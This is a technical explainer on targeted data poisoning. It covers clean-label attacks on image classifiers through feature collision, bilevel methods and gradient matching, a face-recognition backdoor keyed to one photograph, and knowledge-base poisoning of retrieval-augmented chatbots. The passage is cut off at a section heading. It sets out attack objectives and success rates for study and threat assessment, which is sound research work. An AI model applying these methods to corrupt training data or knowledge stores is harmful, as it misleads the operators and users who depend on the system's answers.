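# Targeted data poisoning of image models: is it realistic to aim at one specific image, or only at a whole class?

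## What a targeted poisoning attack aims at

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants data where a machine-learning system or its builders will collect it, and that data later leads the system to give wrong answers. The attacker does not break into the computer that runs the system or change its code.

The older form tampers with training data, the examples a model learns from. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists Gmail's spam filter among the real cases. Google kept updating the filter on newly received mail, and around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain it so that other malicious messages could get through. An attacker could target an image model in the same way by posting altered pictures on the web, where developers collect training images in bulk. Once a model has been trained on those pictures, the damage is in its parameters, and deleting the pictures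 no longer repairs it.

Other systems use retrieval-augmented generation: they first search a knowledge base, a store of texts or images, and give what they find to the model as material for its answer. Knowledge-base poisoning plants items in that store without changing the model. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) recounts a harmless case from February 2026, in which the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. According to his account in the Namibian Sun, less than 24 hours later Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. A day is far too short for retraining, so the systems had presumably looked the page up. The error was also easier to correct than a poisoned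 model, and Gizmodo later found Google answering that no prominent technology journalist is known for competitive hot dog eating.

### Targeted, indiscriminate and backdoor poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts attacks on training data by what the attacker wants from the finished model. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the model to be bad at everything, or at least bad enough that its owner cannot use it. Such attacks tend to be easy to notice because, as NIST points out, the model's ordinary performance figures drop.

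In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker wants the model to give wrong answers on inputs they selected and behave normally on the rest. The survey's example is a street-sign classifier that labels one particular stop sign as a speed limit sign but still classifies nearly all the others correctly. Overall accuracy barely changes, so an operator who monitors only that figure has no reason to suspect an attack.

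In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger pattern, such as a small coloured patch, to some training images and gives all of them a label of their choice. The model learns to associate the patch with that label, and then tends to give the label to any image with the patch, whatever else the image shows.

In practice, backdoor and targeted attacks differ in what has to happen after training. A backdoor does nothing until somebody puts the trigger into the query image, the image that the finished model receives, for example by editing the file or by wearing a certain pair of sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera. A targeted attack needs no change to the query image. The person who submits it may not know the attacker, but the attack depends on someone submitting the right photograph. Papers don't always separate the two terms. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues,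 2024), for example, counts backdoors as a kind of targeted attack. Separating them is better for judging which target is realistic, because a backdoor attacker assumes some control over the query image.

If attackers could write the training labels, they could poison a specific target fairly simply by inserting a few similar images with the wrong label. Researchers therefore mostly study a harder case, called clean-label poisoning, in which attackers change only the pixels, usually too little for anyone to notice, and every altered image keeps the label a human would give it. People already alter images in this way outside the laboratory. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes artists running their work through a tool called Nightshade before posting it, which leaves it looking almost identical to the original.

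### This photograph, this car, this model, all cars

Suppose a company trains a classifier to label pictures of vehicles, and an attacker wants it to label a silver hatchback as "truck". This goal is ambiguous, and published attacks differ in what they target.

The attacker may target one photograph of the hatchback, a file they have while making the poison. An exact-image attack succeeds if the classifier labels that file "truck". It doesn't have to work on a second picture taken a minute later from two steps to the left.

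The target may be a physical object, such as a particular car, rather than one photograph of it. An object-level attack like this must work on future photographs of the car, including ones taken at dusk, from behind, or with the car half hidden.

An attacker may target every hatchback of one make and model, or all cars. Both are class-level attacks, the first on a subgroup and the second on everything under one label. The attacker may never have seen any of the vehicles in the query images.

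Gupta and colleagues place attacks on subgroups between targeted and indiscriminate poisoning, and their formal definition puts all three on one scale. A filter function $F$ returns 1 for images in the target subgroup and 0 for all others. The attacker tries to lower the model's accuracy where $F=1$ while lowering it as little as possible where $F=0$. The attack targets an exact image if $F$ returns 1 for only one image file, and is indiscriminate if $F$ returns 1 for every image. Subgroups between these extremes are usually defined either by labels that people understand, such as "hatchback", or by grouping images that lie close together in the model's internal representation. The second method makes the attack more effective but may produce a group that no real attacker would care about.

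### The two objectives

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, write down the exact-image goal and the object-level goal in the same notation. For one known image $x_t$ the attacker solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x_t),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

and for a target that varies from picture to picture

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim \mathcal{V}_t}\Big[\ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x_t),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big)\Big],$$

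where in both cases

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta,\, \mathcal{S}'(\Delta)\big).$$

The symbol $\Delta$ stands for the small changes the attacker makes to some training images, and $\mathcal{S}'(\Delta)$ for the training set with those changes. The victim trains on that set as usual, by minimising the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, and gets the parameters $\theta'$. The attacker wants the label $y_{\text{adv}}$, here "truck". The loss $\ell$ is small when the model $f_{\theta'}$ gives that label with confidence.

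The problem is hard because one minimisation sits inside the other. The attacker chooses $\Delta$, but its effect becomes visible only after the victim has trained a model. Testing every candidate $\Delta$ with a full training run would take far too long, so attackers use approximations, often computed on their own surrogate model.

The two objectives differ only in the expectation over $\mathcal{V}_t$. For the silver hatchback, $\mathcal{V}_t$ is the distribution of photographs in which it might appear, across viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting. If $\mathcal{V}_t$ puts all its weight on one file, the second objective becomes the first. If it covers every photograph of every car, the second objective describes a class-level attack.

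No attacker can compute that expectation. What they can do is take $m$ photographs of the target and minimise the average loss on those:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_{\theta'}(x_j),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

The attacker hopes that a poison which works on the $m$ known pictures also works on the others. It may not, because it may be fitted too closely to the known ones. Chen and colleagues give the attacker a few photographs from a much larger collection, then test the poison on both the known photographs and those the attacker never used.

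The formulas determine what the attacker must know. Computing the loss for the first objective requires the actual pixels of $x_t$, so a description of the car is not enough. Cinà and colleagues list knowledge of the test images separately from knowledge of the training data and of the model, and note that earlier work had left this assumption unstated although some attacks depend on it. An object-level attacker can work from a handful of photographs of the object. A class-level attacker needs examples of the class, which are usually easy to find, but no particular test image. Widening the target therefore reduces what the attacker must know about the test image, but not about the training data or the model. At every level, the attacker still needs either access to the victim's training set-up or a good enough imitation of it.

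Knowledge-base attacks have the same kind of objective, but without a training step inside it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) choose a set of questions and a false answer to each, such as "Tim Cook" for who runs OpenAI. They then look for texts to plant that maximise the share of those questions for which the system gives the chosen false answer. *ToxicRAG* (September 2026) plants one document per question to maximise the probability that the answer adopts the attacker's claim. Both start from the wording of a known question, much as an exact-image attack starts from a known file.

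### What a success rate counts

An attack on a single input either succeeds or fails. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) presents it as a game in which the victim trains a model on the poisoned data, and the attacker wins if the model gives the desired label to one chosen test point. To report a success rate as a percentage, researchers must repeat the game or run more tests on the same model, and they do this in different ways.

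In exact-image work, the success rate is normally a share of trials, each with its own target photograph and its own poison. In object-level work it is a share of photographs of the object, and in class-level work a share of images from the class. Zou and colleagues report the share of target questions that receive the attacker's answer. A success rate of 90% in an exact-image paper therefore means that about nine in ten attackers, each with their own target photograph, would succeed, not that the model misreads nine in ten photographs of the hatchback. The rate is also an average over targets that the researchers picked at random, so it can hide very poor results on the hardest ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this objection to current practice in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*

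A held-out query is one that the attacker did not use to make the poison. Cinà and colleagues criticise several well-known clean-label attacks for being optimised and tested on the same images, which raises the success rate and does not show that the attack would work on even slightly different pictures. That test is correct if the attacker wants one particular file misread, but it is a mistake to assume the same success rate for an actual car in the street.

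Some apparent successes are not caused by the attack. If a clean model already misclassifies 3% of hatchbacks as trucks and a poisoned model misclassifies 5%, the attack has added two percentage points. The definition that Gupta and colleagues use for subgroups accounts for this by subtracting the poisoned model's accuracy from a clean model's.

### Exposure

A success rate describes what happens once a query from the target has arrived. How often such queries arrive is a separate matter. Call the share of all queries that fall within the attacker's target its exposure. The two combine in one sum:

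$$\text{expected wrong answers per query} = \sum_{q \,\in\, \text{target}} p(q)\, s(q),$$

where $p(q)$ is the probability that the next query to reach the system is $q$, and $s(q)$ is the chance that the attack works on $q$. If $s$ is the same for every query in the target, the sum is simply exposure times success rate.

If a photo service receives a million images a month, an attack that works 90% of the time on one particular photograph causes no wrong answers unless someone submits that photograph. A much weaker attack, which works on 20% of all car images, causes 10,000 wrong answers a month if cars make up 5% of the images (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 of the total). The table shows the levels between these two. All its numbers are invented, as is the assumption that the success rate falls as the target widens.

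| Target | Queries per million within the target | Success rate | Wrong answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| This photograph, never submitted | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| This photograph, submitted once | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| This car | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| This model of car | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| All cars | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |

To match the last row, the single photograph would have to make up about 11,000 of a million queries. That is conceivable for a viral picture, but hardly for a snapshot of a parked hatchback.

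When $s$ varies within the target, a published success rate may be the wrong number to put into the sum. Suppose 90% of the pictures people take of the hatchback show its front, where the attack works one time in ten, and 10% show its rear, where it works nine times in ten. A researcher who tests equal numbers of both will report 50%, but the success rate on users' pictures would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

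The target in the sum can also be larger than the one the attacker declared. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes planted texts that produce the attacker's answer to related questions as well as the chosen one, so those questions also belong in the sum.

A wide target requires a larger poisoning budget, the amount of data that the attacker controls, because NIST notes that attacks on a subgroup need a number of poisoned samples proportional to its size. A wide target also makes the attack easier to detect. If the service would otherwise have labelled those cars correctly, the 10,000 wrong answers per million lower its overall accuracy by one percentage point and its accuracy on cars by 20 points. An operator who checks accuracy by class would almost certainly notice the drop for cars. The exact-image attack leaves both figures unchanged.

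The sum also assumes that all wrong answers are equally valuable, which isn't true for some attackers. Someone who wants one forbidden picture to pass a filter has no use for 10,000 misclassified cars. If that person can upload the picture themselves, its $p(q)$ depends on them rather than on the public's habits, and one submission may be enough.

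## One fixed photograph: the first attacks on image classifiers

Between 2017 and 2020, four papers showed that clean-label poisoning can work on neural networks that classify images. In nearly all their experiments, the researchers took a target photograph from a standard test collection, used its pixels to make the poison, trained a model on the poisoned data and gave the model the same file to classify. The networks are small and old by current standards, so the success rates shouldn't be read as estimates for a model trained today.

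### Altering one training image

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, mainly wanted to explain why a model makes a given prediction. Their tool, the influence function, estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training image were slightly different. It can trace a wrong answer back to the training images behind it, but an attacker can also use it to choose how to change a training image. For a training image $z$ and a test image $z_{\text{test}}$, the estimate is

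$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})^{\top} = -\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor describes how each pixel of $z$ affects the gradient, which determines how training on that image changes the model's parameters $\theta$. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts the change in the gradient into a change in the trained parameters. The first factor converts that into a change in the loss on the test image. The result gives a direction in which to change the pixels of $z$. Koh and Liang took a small step in that direction, retrained the model and repeated this 100 times.

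Koh and Liang attacked Inception v3, a network with publicly available trained parameters. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They then targeted each of those 591 images separately, with a new poisoned training set each time. Altering one training image flipped the prediction on 57% of the targets, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten (about 0.6% of the training set) flipped all but one.

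Koh and Liang made changes too small for anyone to see. An ordinary 8-bit image file couldn't store them either, because rounding each pixel to the usual 256 levels would restore the original picture. This was therefore a demonstration on a researcher's own machine. Koh and Liang warn of a serious risk wherever attackers can influence training data, but they don't discuss how an attacker would get hold of the test image.

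### Feature collision

A simpler method came from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. It relies on the fact that a classifier network has two parts. The earlier layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features, and the last layer draws a flat boundary between the classes in the space of those features. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label one photograph of a fish, $t$, as a dog. They take an ordinary photograph of a dog, $b$, and look for a poison image

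$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2.$$

The first term brings the poison's features close to those of the fish. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the dog photograph, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. The result is called a feature collision because the features of $p$ nearly match those of the fish, even though a person who looks at $p$ sees a dog and labels it as one.

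When the victim trains the last layer, the boundary has to move until $p$ lies on the dog side. The fish photograph has almost the same features as $p$, so it usually ends up on the dog side too. Training doesn't correct this error because the fish photograph isn't in the training set.

The method suits transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network that someone else trained to a new task. If the developer freezes the earlier layers, $\phi$ stays the same, and a collision the attacker computed on the public network also holds in the victim's copy. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and its parameters but not the rest of the training data. They consider this reasonable because developers often reuse the same few public networks.

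Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and the same dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang, with one poison image in a training set of 1,801. They repeated the experiment for 1,099 target photographs, and the attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Average accuracy on the test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They acknowledge that the task favoured the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every training label, including the poison's. They say that a 100% success rate is not generally achievable in transfer learning, and a referee in NIPS's reviews of *Poison Frogs!* (2018) asked them to tone down their claims about it or add evidence.

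Feature collision is much harder when the victim also adjusts the earlier layers. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) call this end-to-end transfer learning, as opposed to linear transfer learning, in which only the last layer changes. Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack in this setting on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes. They call the experiment "end-to-end training", but the network started from trained parameters. A single poison failed because it depended on a flaw in the early layers, which gave a frog picture the features of an airplane, and training on that picture with the label "frog" corrected the flaw. The poison's features moved back among the frogs and away from the target, which stayed among the airplanes.

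To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from 50 different base pictures and laid a faint copy of the target over each, at 30% opacity. In 30 trials on randomly chosen bird photographs, about 60% of the attacks succeeded. For airplanes the figure was 53%, rising to 70% when they chose the 50 airplanes that the clean model had classified correctly but with least confidence. The overlay makes it harder to call the poisons clean-label. Shafahi and colleagues say that people often find the overlay hard to recognise at this opacity, but concede that some of the poisoned frogs don't look clean.

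Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, made collisions less dependent on the exact network by surrounding the target with several poisons in feature space. Any flat boundary that puts all the poisons on the dog side must also put the target there, because it lies between them. The attack still requires features that are largely settled before the poisons are added. When a victim trains from scratch, the parameters start out random and the features develop with the poisons already in the training set under their ordinary labels, so the attacker has no fixed $\phi$ in which to arrange a collision.

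### Looking two steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the nested minimisation in the exact-image objective, an approach called bilevel poisoning. Instead of following a whole training run for every adjustment of the changes $\Delta$, they followed two steps of it:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_0}, \mathcal{S}'(\Delta)\big), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_1}, \mathcal{S}'(\Delta)\big),$$

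$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta - \beta\, \nabla_\Delta\, \ell\big(f_{\theta_2}(x_t),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

The first line is ordinary training on the poisoned set, with step size $\alpha$. The second adjusts the poison so that the target's loss toward the wrong label would have been lower after those two steps, with $\beta$ setting the size of the adjustment.

A poison made for one network at one moment in its training does not carry over to others. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the target's loss over 24 surrogate models, each at a different stage of training, and repeatedly restarted them from new random parameters. In the run they examined most closely, two training steps were never enough to make the surrogates misclassify the target on average. The poison shifted each model only slightly, but a victim model trains for thousands of steps, and the small shifts accumulated.

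They first repeated the fine-tuning experiment on CIFAR-10, where their attack reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons, or 0.05% of the training set. They then attacked networks trained from scratch, which no earlier clean-label attack on deep networks had managed to poison. For each of two pairs of classes (birds labelled as dogs, and airplanes as frogs), they took ten target images, made a separate set of poisons for each image and trained six networks on each set. With 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set, between 40% and 90% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the pair. Feature collision had a 0% success rate on the bird-to-dog task at every budget they tried.

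They also uploaded poisoned CIFAR-10 data to Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier for its customers without revealing the network or the training settings. Across 20 trained models, the success rate was just over 15% at a budget of 0.5%. That is low, but the attackers knew only the data and the target file, which they supplied, and had to guess everything else about the victim.

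### Matching a gradient

The attack in Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, starts from what an attacker would do with no restrictions. To have a photograph of an otter labelled "Labrador retriever", they would simply add it to the training set with that label. At each training step the mislabelled otter would then contribute a gradient that moves the parameters toward the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker can't add the otter, but they can alter real Labrador photographs until those produce a similar gradient. Write $g_{\text{adv}}$ for the gradient that the mislabelled otter would produce and $g_{\text{poison}}$ for the sum of the gradients of the altered Labradors, each with its correct label:

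$$g_{\text{adv}} = \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_t), y_{\text{adv}}\big), \qquad g_{\text{poison}} = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \Delta_i), y_i\big).$$

The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\, g_{\text{poison}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poison}}\|},$$

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two. Only the direction has to match, because the size of gradients varies greatly in the course of training.

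To see why this lowers the target's loss, consider one training step of size $\alpha$ along the full gradient $g$, which combines clean and poisoned images. To first order,

$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \approx \ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\langle g_{\text{adv}},\, g\rangle,$$

where $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is the target's loss toward the wrong label. If $g$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$ are less than 90 degrees apart, the inner product is positive and the loss goes down. The victim is only trying to fit correctly labelled pictures, but each such step also makes the otter a little more likely to come out as a Labrador.

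Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this for whole training runs. If the steps are small enough and the angle stays clearly below 90 degrees, the target's loss keeps falling and training approaches a point where that loss levels off. The proof doesn't guarantee that the angle will stay below 90 degrees. The attacker matches the gradients only at the parameters of a single model trained on clean data, and has to hope that the match holds elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but not on clean data.

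The table gives success rates against victim models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning budget of 1%. The experiment used ten targets, with eight victims trained for each. The results for feature collision and *Bullseye Polytope* come from using the objectives of those earlier attacks in the paper's own procedure.

| Attack objective | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 (18 layers) |
|---|---|---|
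| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| *Bullseye Polytope* | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| *MetaPoison*, in full | 35% | 43% |

Feature collision almost never works on the deeper network but succeeded about half the time on the shallow one. On the shallow network, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, twice the limit on ResNet-18 and four times the additive limit in *MetaPoison*. The tighter limit in *MetaPoison* may explain why Huang and colleagues saw no successes. The claim that feature collision fails when the victim trains from scratch therefore holds for deep networks and small changes, not for every network.

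Gradient matching also takes little enough computation to use on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues report 80% success against ResNet-18 after altering 0.05% of the training images, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 out of 255. They trained one victim model for each of ten targets, so the attack succeeded on eight of them. All the altered images come from the class whose label the attacker wants, and Huang and colleagues point out that one of 1,000 equal classes makes up only 0.1% of the data. An attacker who alters 0.05% of the data has therefore altered roughly half the pictures in that class. On Google's AutoML, with larger changes and a single target, the wrong label came first in one run out of five.

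### Why other images keep their labels

The poisoned ResNet-18 correctly classified 92.08% of the other CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 92.22% for a clean one. There are few poisoned images, and they still show dogs labeled "dog", so the model learns the ordinary classes much as before. The alterations to these images add a gradient that matches the one for mislabeling a particular picture, so training shifts the model's weights in that direction. The direction is usually different for other pictures, so the alterations have little effect on them.

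When Geiping and colleagues aimed one poison at several targets, the success rate per target dropped quickly. At a fixed budget of 1%, it was 90% for one target, 65% for two and 36% for four. The targets shared a class but were otherwise unrelated, and attacking one evidently did little to help attack another. With 16 targets and a budget of 4%, only 18% of the attacks succeeded.

Overall accuracy is a coarse check, however. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a drop of 0.14 percentage points is a net loss of about 14 pictures. If the poison also made the model misclassify a few pictures that closely resemble the target, overall accuracy would barely change, and a random test set may contain no such pictures. The result rules out broad damage to the model, but it does not show whether the model would also misclassify a second photograph of the same otter.

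### From a photograph to a person

The papers often describe their attacks as if the target were a person or an object. In the abstract of *Poison Frogs!*, Shafahi and colleagues write that an attacker could add a correctly labelled image to the training set of a face-recognition system and "control the identity of a chosen person at test time". They mention a staffed security desk and a building entrance, where a guard would stop anyone wearing a disguise. Geiping and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a system that screens pictures of luggage to classify "their particular piece of luggage" as safe. Huang and colleagues call a single target "a straightforward and realistic scenario".

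The papers discuss only briefly how the attacker comes to know the image. Shafahi and colleagues write that in their method an attacker "first chooses a target instance from the test set". Geiping and colleagues say that the attacker "chooses specific target data a-priori", and note that backdoor attacks, by contrast, allow for unknown target images. Choosing the image in advance is easy in an experiment, because the researcher already has the test set. But a camera at a security desk takes a new picture at every visit, and that picture does not exist when the attacker makes the poison.

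None of the experiments used faces, so the claim about a person rests on an inference from one file to later photographs. For feature collision, a little algebra shows what the inference requires. Let the last layer compute a score $s(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + c$, with the wrong label appearing when the score is positive. For a new photograph $t'$ of the same person,

$$s(t') = s(t) + w \cdot \big(\phi(t') - \phi(t)\big).$$

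The attack carries over to a new photograph if its features are close enough to the old one's that the last term does not cancel the positive $s(t)$. Developers train face-recognition systems to give photographs of one person similar features, so a poison that works on one picture might well work on others of that person. But Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack only on $t$, using a network that sorts dogs from fish.

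They stopped searching for a poison once its features were within 3 units of the target's, or when the search ran out of iterations. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two pictures in the training data. A poison within that limit was therefore closer to its target than any two training photographs were to each other, so its success is weak evidence about whether the attack would work on a new photograph at an ordinary distance. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, or about two of the 1,099 test images, so the boundary moved past very few other pictures. But the test images showed other animals, and two photographs of one face may be much closer together.

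The closest thing to a direct test is a small experiment in Koh and Liang's paper. They collected 30 photographs of the first author's dog in various poses and settings, and altered one training image to raise the average loss over all of them. The model then misclassified 16 of the 30, which shows that one poisoned image can affect many views of the same animal. But Koh and Liang had used those 30 photographs to make the poison, so the result doesn't measure how often the attack would work on a new photograph of the dog. The training image was also an unusually good one to attack, since it showed both a dog and a fish and was the picture the model was least certain about.

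Huang and colleagues tried something similar in an appendix, with more than ten altered versions of one target, and report double-digit success rates. Those versions were computer-made variations, though, not new photographs. Preparing for variation can help. When Geiping and colleagues let the victim randomly crop and flip its training pictures, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 32.5%, and it recovered to 91% once they simulated the same changes while making the poison. That protected the poison against changes to the training images, but the target file did not change.

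The same gap appears in an attack that Huang and colleagues call self-concealment, in which people submit altered photos of themselves to a face-identification system so that it will fail to recognise them later. They tested the idea on birds and airplanes from CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10%, and counted any wrong label as a success. The attack succeeded 100% of the time for birds and 95% for airplanes, but these rates are for target files that they had used to make the poison. Someone who wants to avoid being recognised by a camera needs the attack to work on pictures they have never seen.

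Shafahi and colleagues suggest one method that would not depend on a single file, though they report no experiment on it. To have Bob recognised as Alice, an attacker could insert pictures of Bob into group photographs that also show Alice. A model trained on enough of these photographs under Alice's name might learn to connect that name with Bob's face in general.

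## Who can bring the target image to the model

An attacker targeting one exact image needs write access to the training data and some assurance that somebody will submit the known photograph to the trained model. Someone who can post pictures where a developer will collect them may have no influence over what users later upload, while a user who uploads pictures every day may be unable to change the training data.

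### Four ways an image can arrive

In the simplest case, the attacker submits the image, so an attack on that exact image is enough. For example, someone who wants a forbidden picture to pass a marketplace's filter already has the file and decides when to upload it. The service may shrink and recompress the picture before classifying it, but it probably treats every upload in much the same way, so the attacker can allow for the change.

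Other people may submit an image that is already public. Many shops use the manufacturer's photograph of a product, and people reuse a profile picture from one site to the next. The attacker can download the picture long before the victim trains the model, but the file that somebody uploads a year later may be a screenshot or a cropped and resaved copy.

The picture at a web address can also change. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied LAION-400M, a list of links to about 400 million captioned web images. They compared the pictures at the list's release in November 2021 with what the same links returned in August 2022, and found 183 million modified images. That count doesn't separate resized copies from replaced pictures, and it doesn't cover copies that users upload elsewhere. Still, an attacker who relies on a published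 picture should expect a somewhat different file to arrive. An exact-image attack with some tolerance fits this case. In the notation of the object-level objective, $\mathcal{V}_t$ would cover the altered copies of one photograph, a much narrower range than all photographs of one object.

When a camera takes a new photo of an object or a face, the attacker cannot have the image file in advance. The attacker may know the object very well, or even own it, but can only guess at the angle, light and distance, so this case calls for an object-level attack. An attacker who owns the object has some control over when it appears in front of the camera.

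Finally, a stranger may submit a picture the attacker has never seen, of a subject the attacker has never seen, as when a birdwatcher uploads a photograph of a sparrow to an identification app. The attacker knows only what kind of picture to expect, so the attack has to work on the whole class. Cropping and recompression are then a small part of the variation it must work despite. But the attacker doesn't have to predict what any particular person will do, because somebody will eventually upload a picture of a sparrow.

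### One face photograph as a key

A face-recognition attack from 2017 falls between a fixed file and a new photograph. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, imagine a building that replaces its badges with face recognition, and an attacker who wants the system to mistake them for an employee with access to most rooms. In what they call an input-instance-key attack, the attacker chooses one photograph of their own face as the key $k$. The queries that should then work are

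$$\Sigma(k) = \big\{\operatorname{clip}(k + \delta) \;:\; \delta \in [-5, 5]^{H \times W \times 3}\big\}.$$

Here $k$ is the list of the photograph's pixel values, each between 0 and 255, for an image of height $H$ and width $W$ in three colours. The noise $\delta$ changes each value by at most 5, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 255. The attacker draws five noisy copies from this set, labels them with the employee's name and adds them to the training data. A person checking the pictures would see the wrong face, so this isn't clean-label poisoning. Chen, Liu and colleagues assume the attacker is an insider or intruder who can add a few items without the data team noticing.

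They call the attack a backdoor, but nobody adds a trigger to the query. The photograph itself triggers the attack, so the attack targets one exact image and tolerates some noise in it.

They tested the attack on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. After training a network from scratch on the poisoned set, they gave it the key photograph and 20 new noisy copies. In each of ten repetitions, the success rate was 100%, and accuracy on ordinary faces stayed within about a third of a percentage point of the clean model's. The network had not trained on the 20 copies, but they came from the same narrow set of images as the poison.

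Chen, Liu and colleagues use the noise, which shifts each pixel value by 2% of its range, to represent differences between cameras. But a second photograph of a face also differs in pose, lighting and expression, which the noise doesn't change. The noise is more like the effect of recompressing a picture. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a poison can tolerate slight damage to a published picture, though not that it can tolerate cropping. It is weak evidence that a poison would work on a person who walks up to a camera.

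They also took 50 photographs of five friends, from five angles and in two kinds of glasses. The attack again succeeded every time, whichever photograph they chose as the key. But they still tested it with the key photograph itself, and didn't check whether a poison made from a front view would work on a side view.

For new photographs of new people, the researchers switched to using a real pair of glasses as a backdoor trigger. They made the poison from pictures of four friends and digitally edited faces, then tested it on the fifth friend wearing the same glasses. With sunglasses, the attack reached a 100% success rate for two of the five people with 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the others even with 200. With reading glasses, it reached at least 20% for everyone with 80 poisoned images. These tests come much closer to the conditions at a real entrance, and the attack relied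 on the person wearing the glasses.

### Why not alter the query?

Exact-image attacks fit best when the attacker submits the image, but poisoning may then be a waste of effort because the attacker can usually edit the file first. They could add an adversarial perturbation, a small change that makes an already trained model misclassify the image. This attack, called evasion, requires no access to the training data and no wait for the victim to retrain. If it fails, the attacker can often try again soon after. A backdoor trigger does require poisoning, but the attacker can then use it on any number of images, while an exact-image poison works on only one.

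Surveys of practitioners support this objection. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could access in their systems. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, was to let outsiders submit queries and see the results, with no access to the training data or the model. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data, and 4.7% said that outsiders could access both the training data and the queries. By this count, about seven in ten systems whose training data was open to outsiders also accepted their queries.

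Only two respondents described a system in which outsiders could access the training data and nothing else. In that setting an attacker could attempt poisoning but not evasion, and Grosse and colleagues note that 10 of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier survey rely on it. The respondents worked on many kinds of AI, not just image models, and about a quarter left at least one of the access questions blank. People who can submit an image also can't always edit it. Even so, far more outsiders could probably attempt evasion than poisoning.

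Real attackers may bother with neither. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by researchers from universities and industry, argues that attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about software that detects intruders in network traffic. It argues that outsiders can't see the gradients of a deployed model, and that the most practical attack is to make changes that require no knowledge of the model. Images differ from network traffic, but someone facing an image filter also has simple options, such as cropping the picture or taking another from a different side, so poisoning a model to target one exact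 image has to be worth the extra effort.

### When the submitter can't change the image

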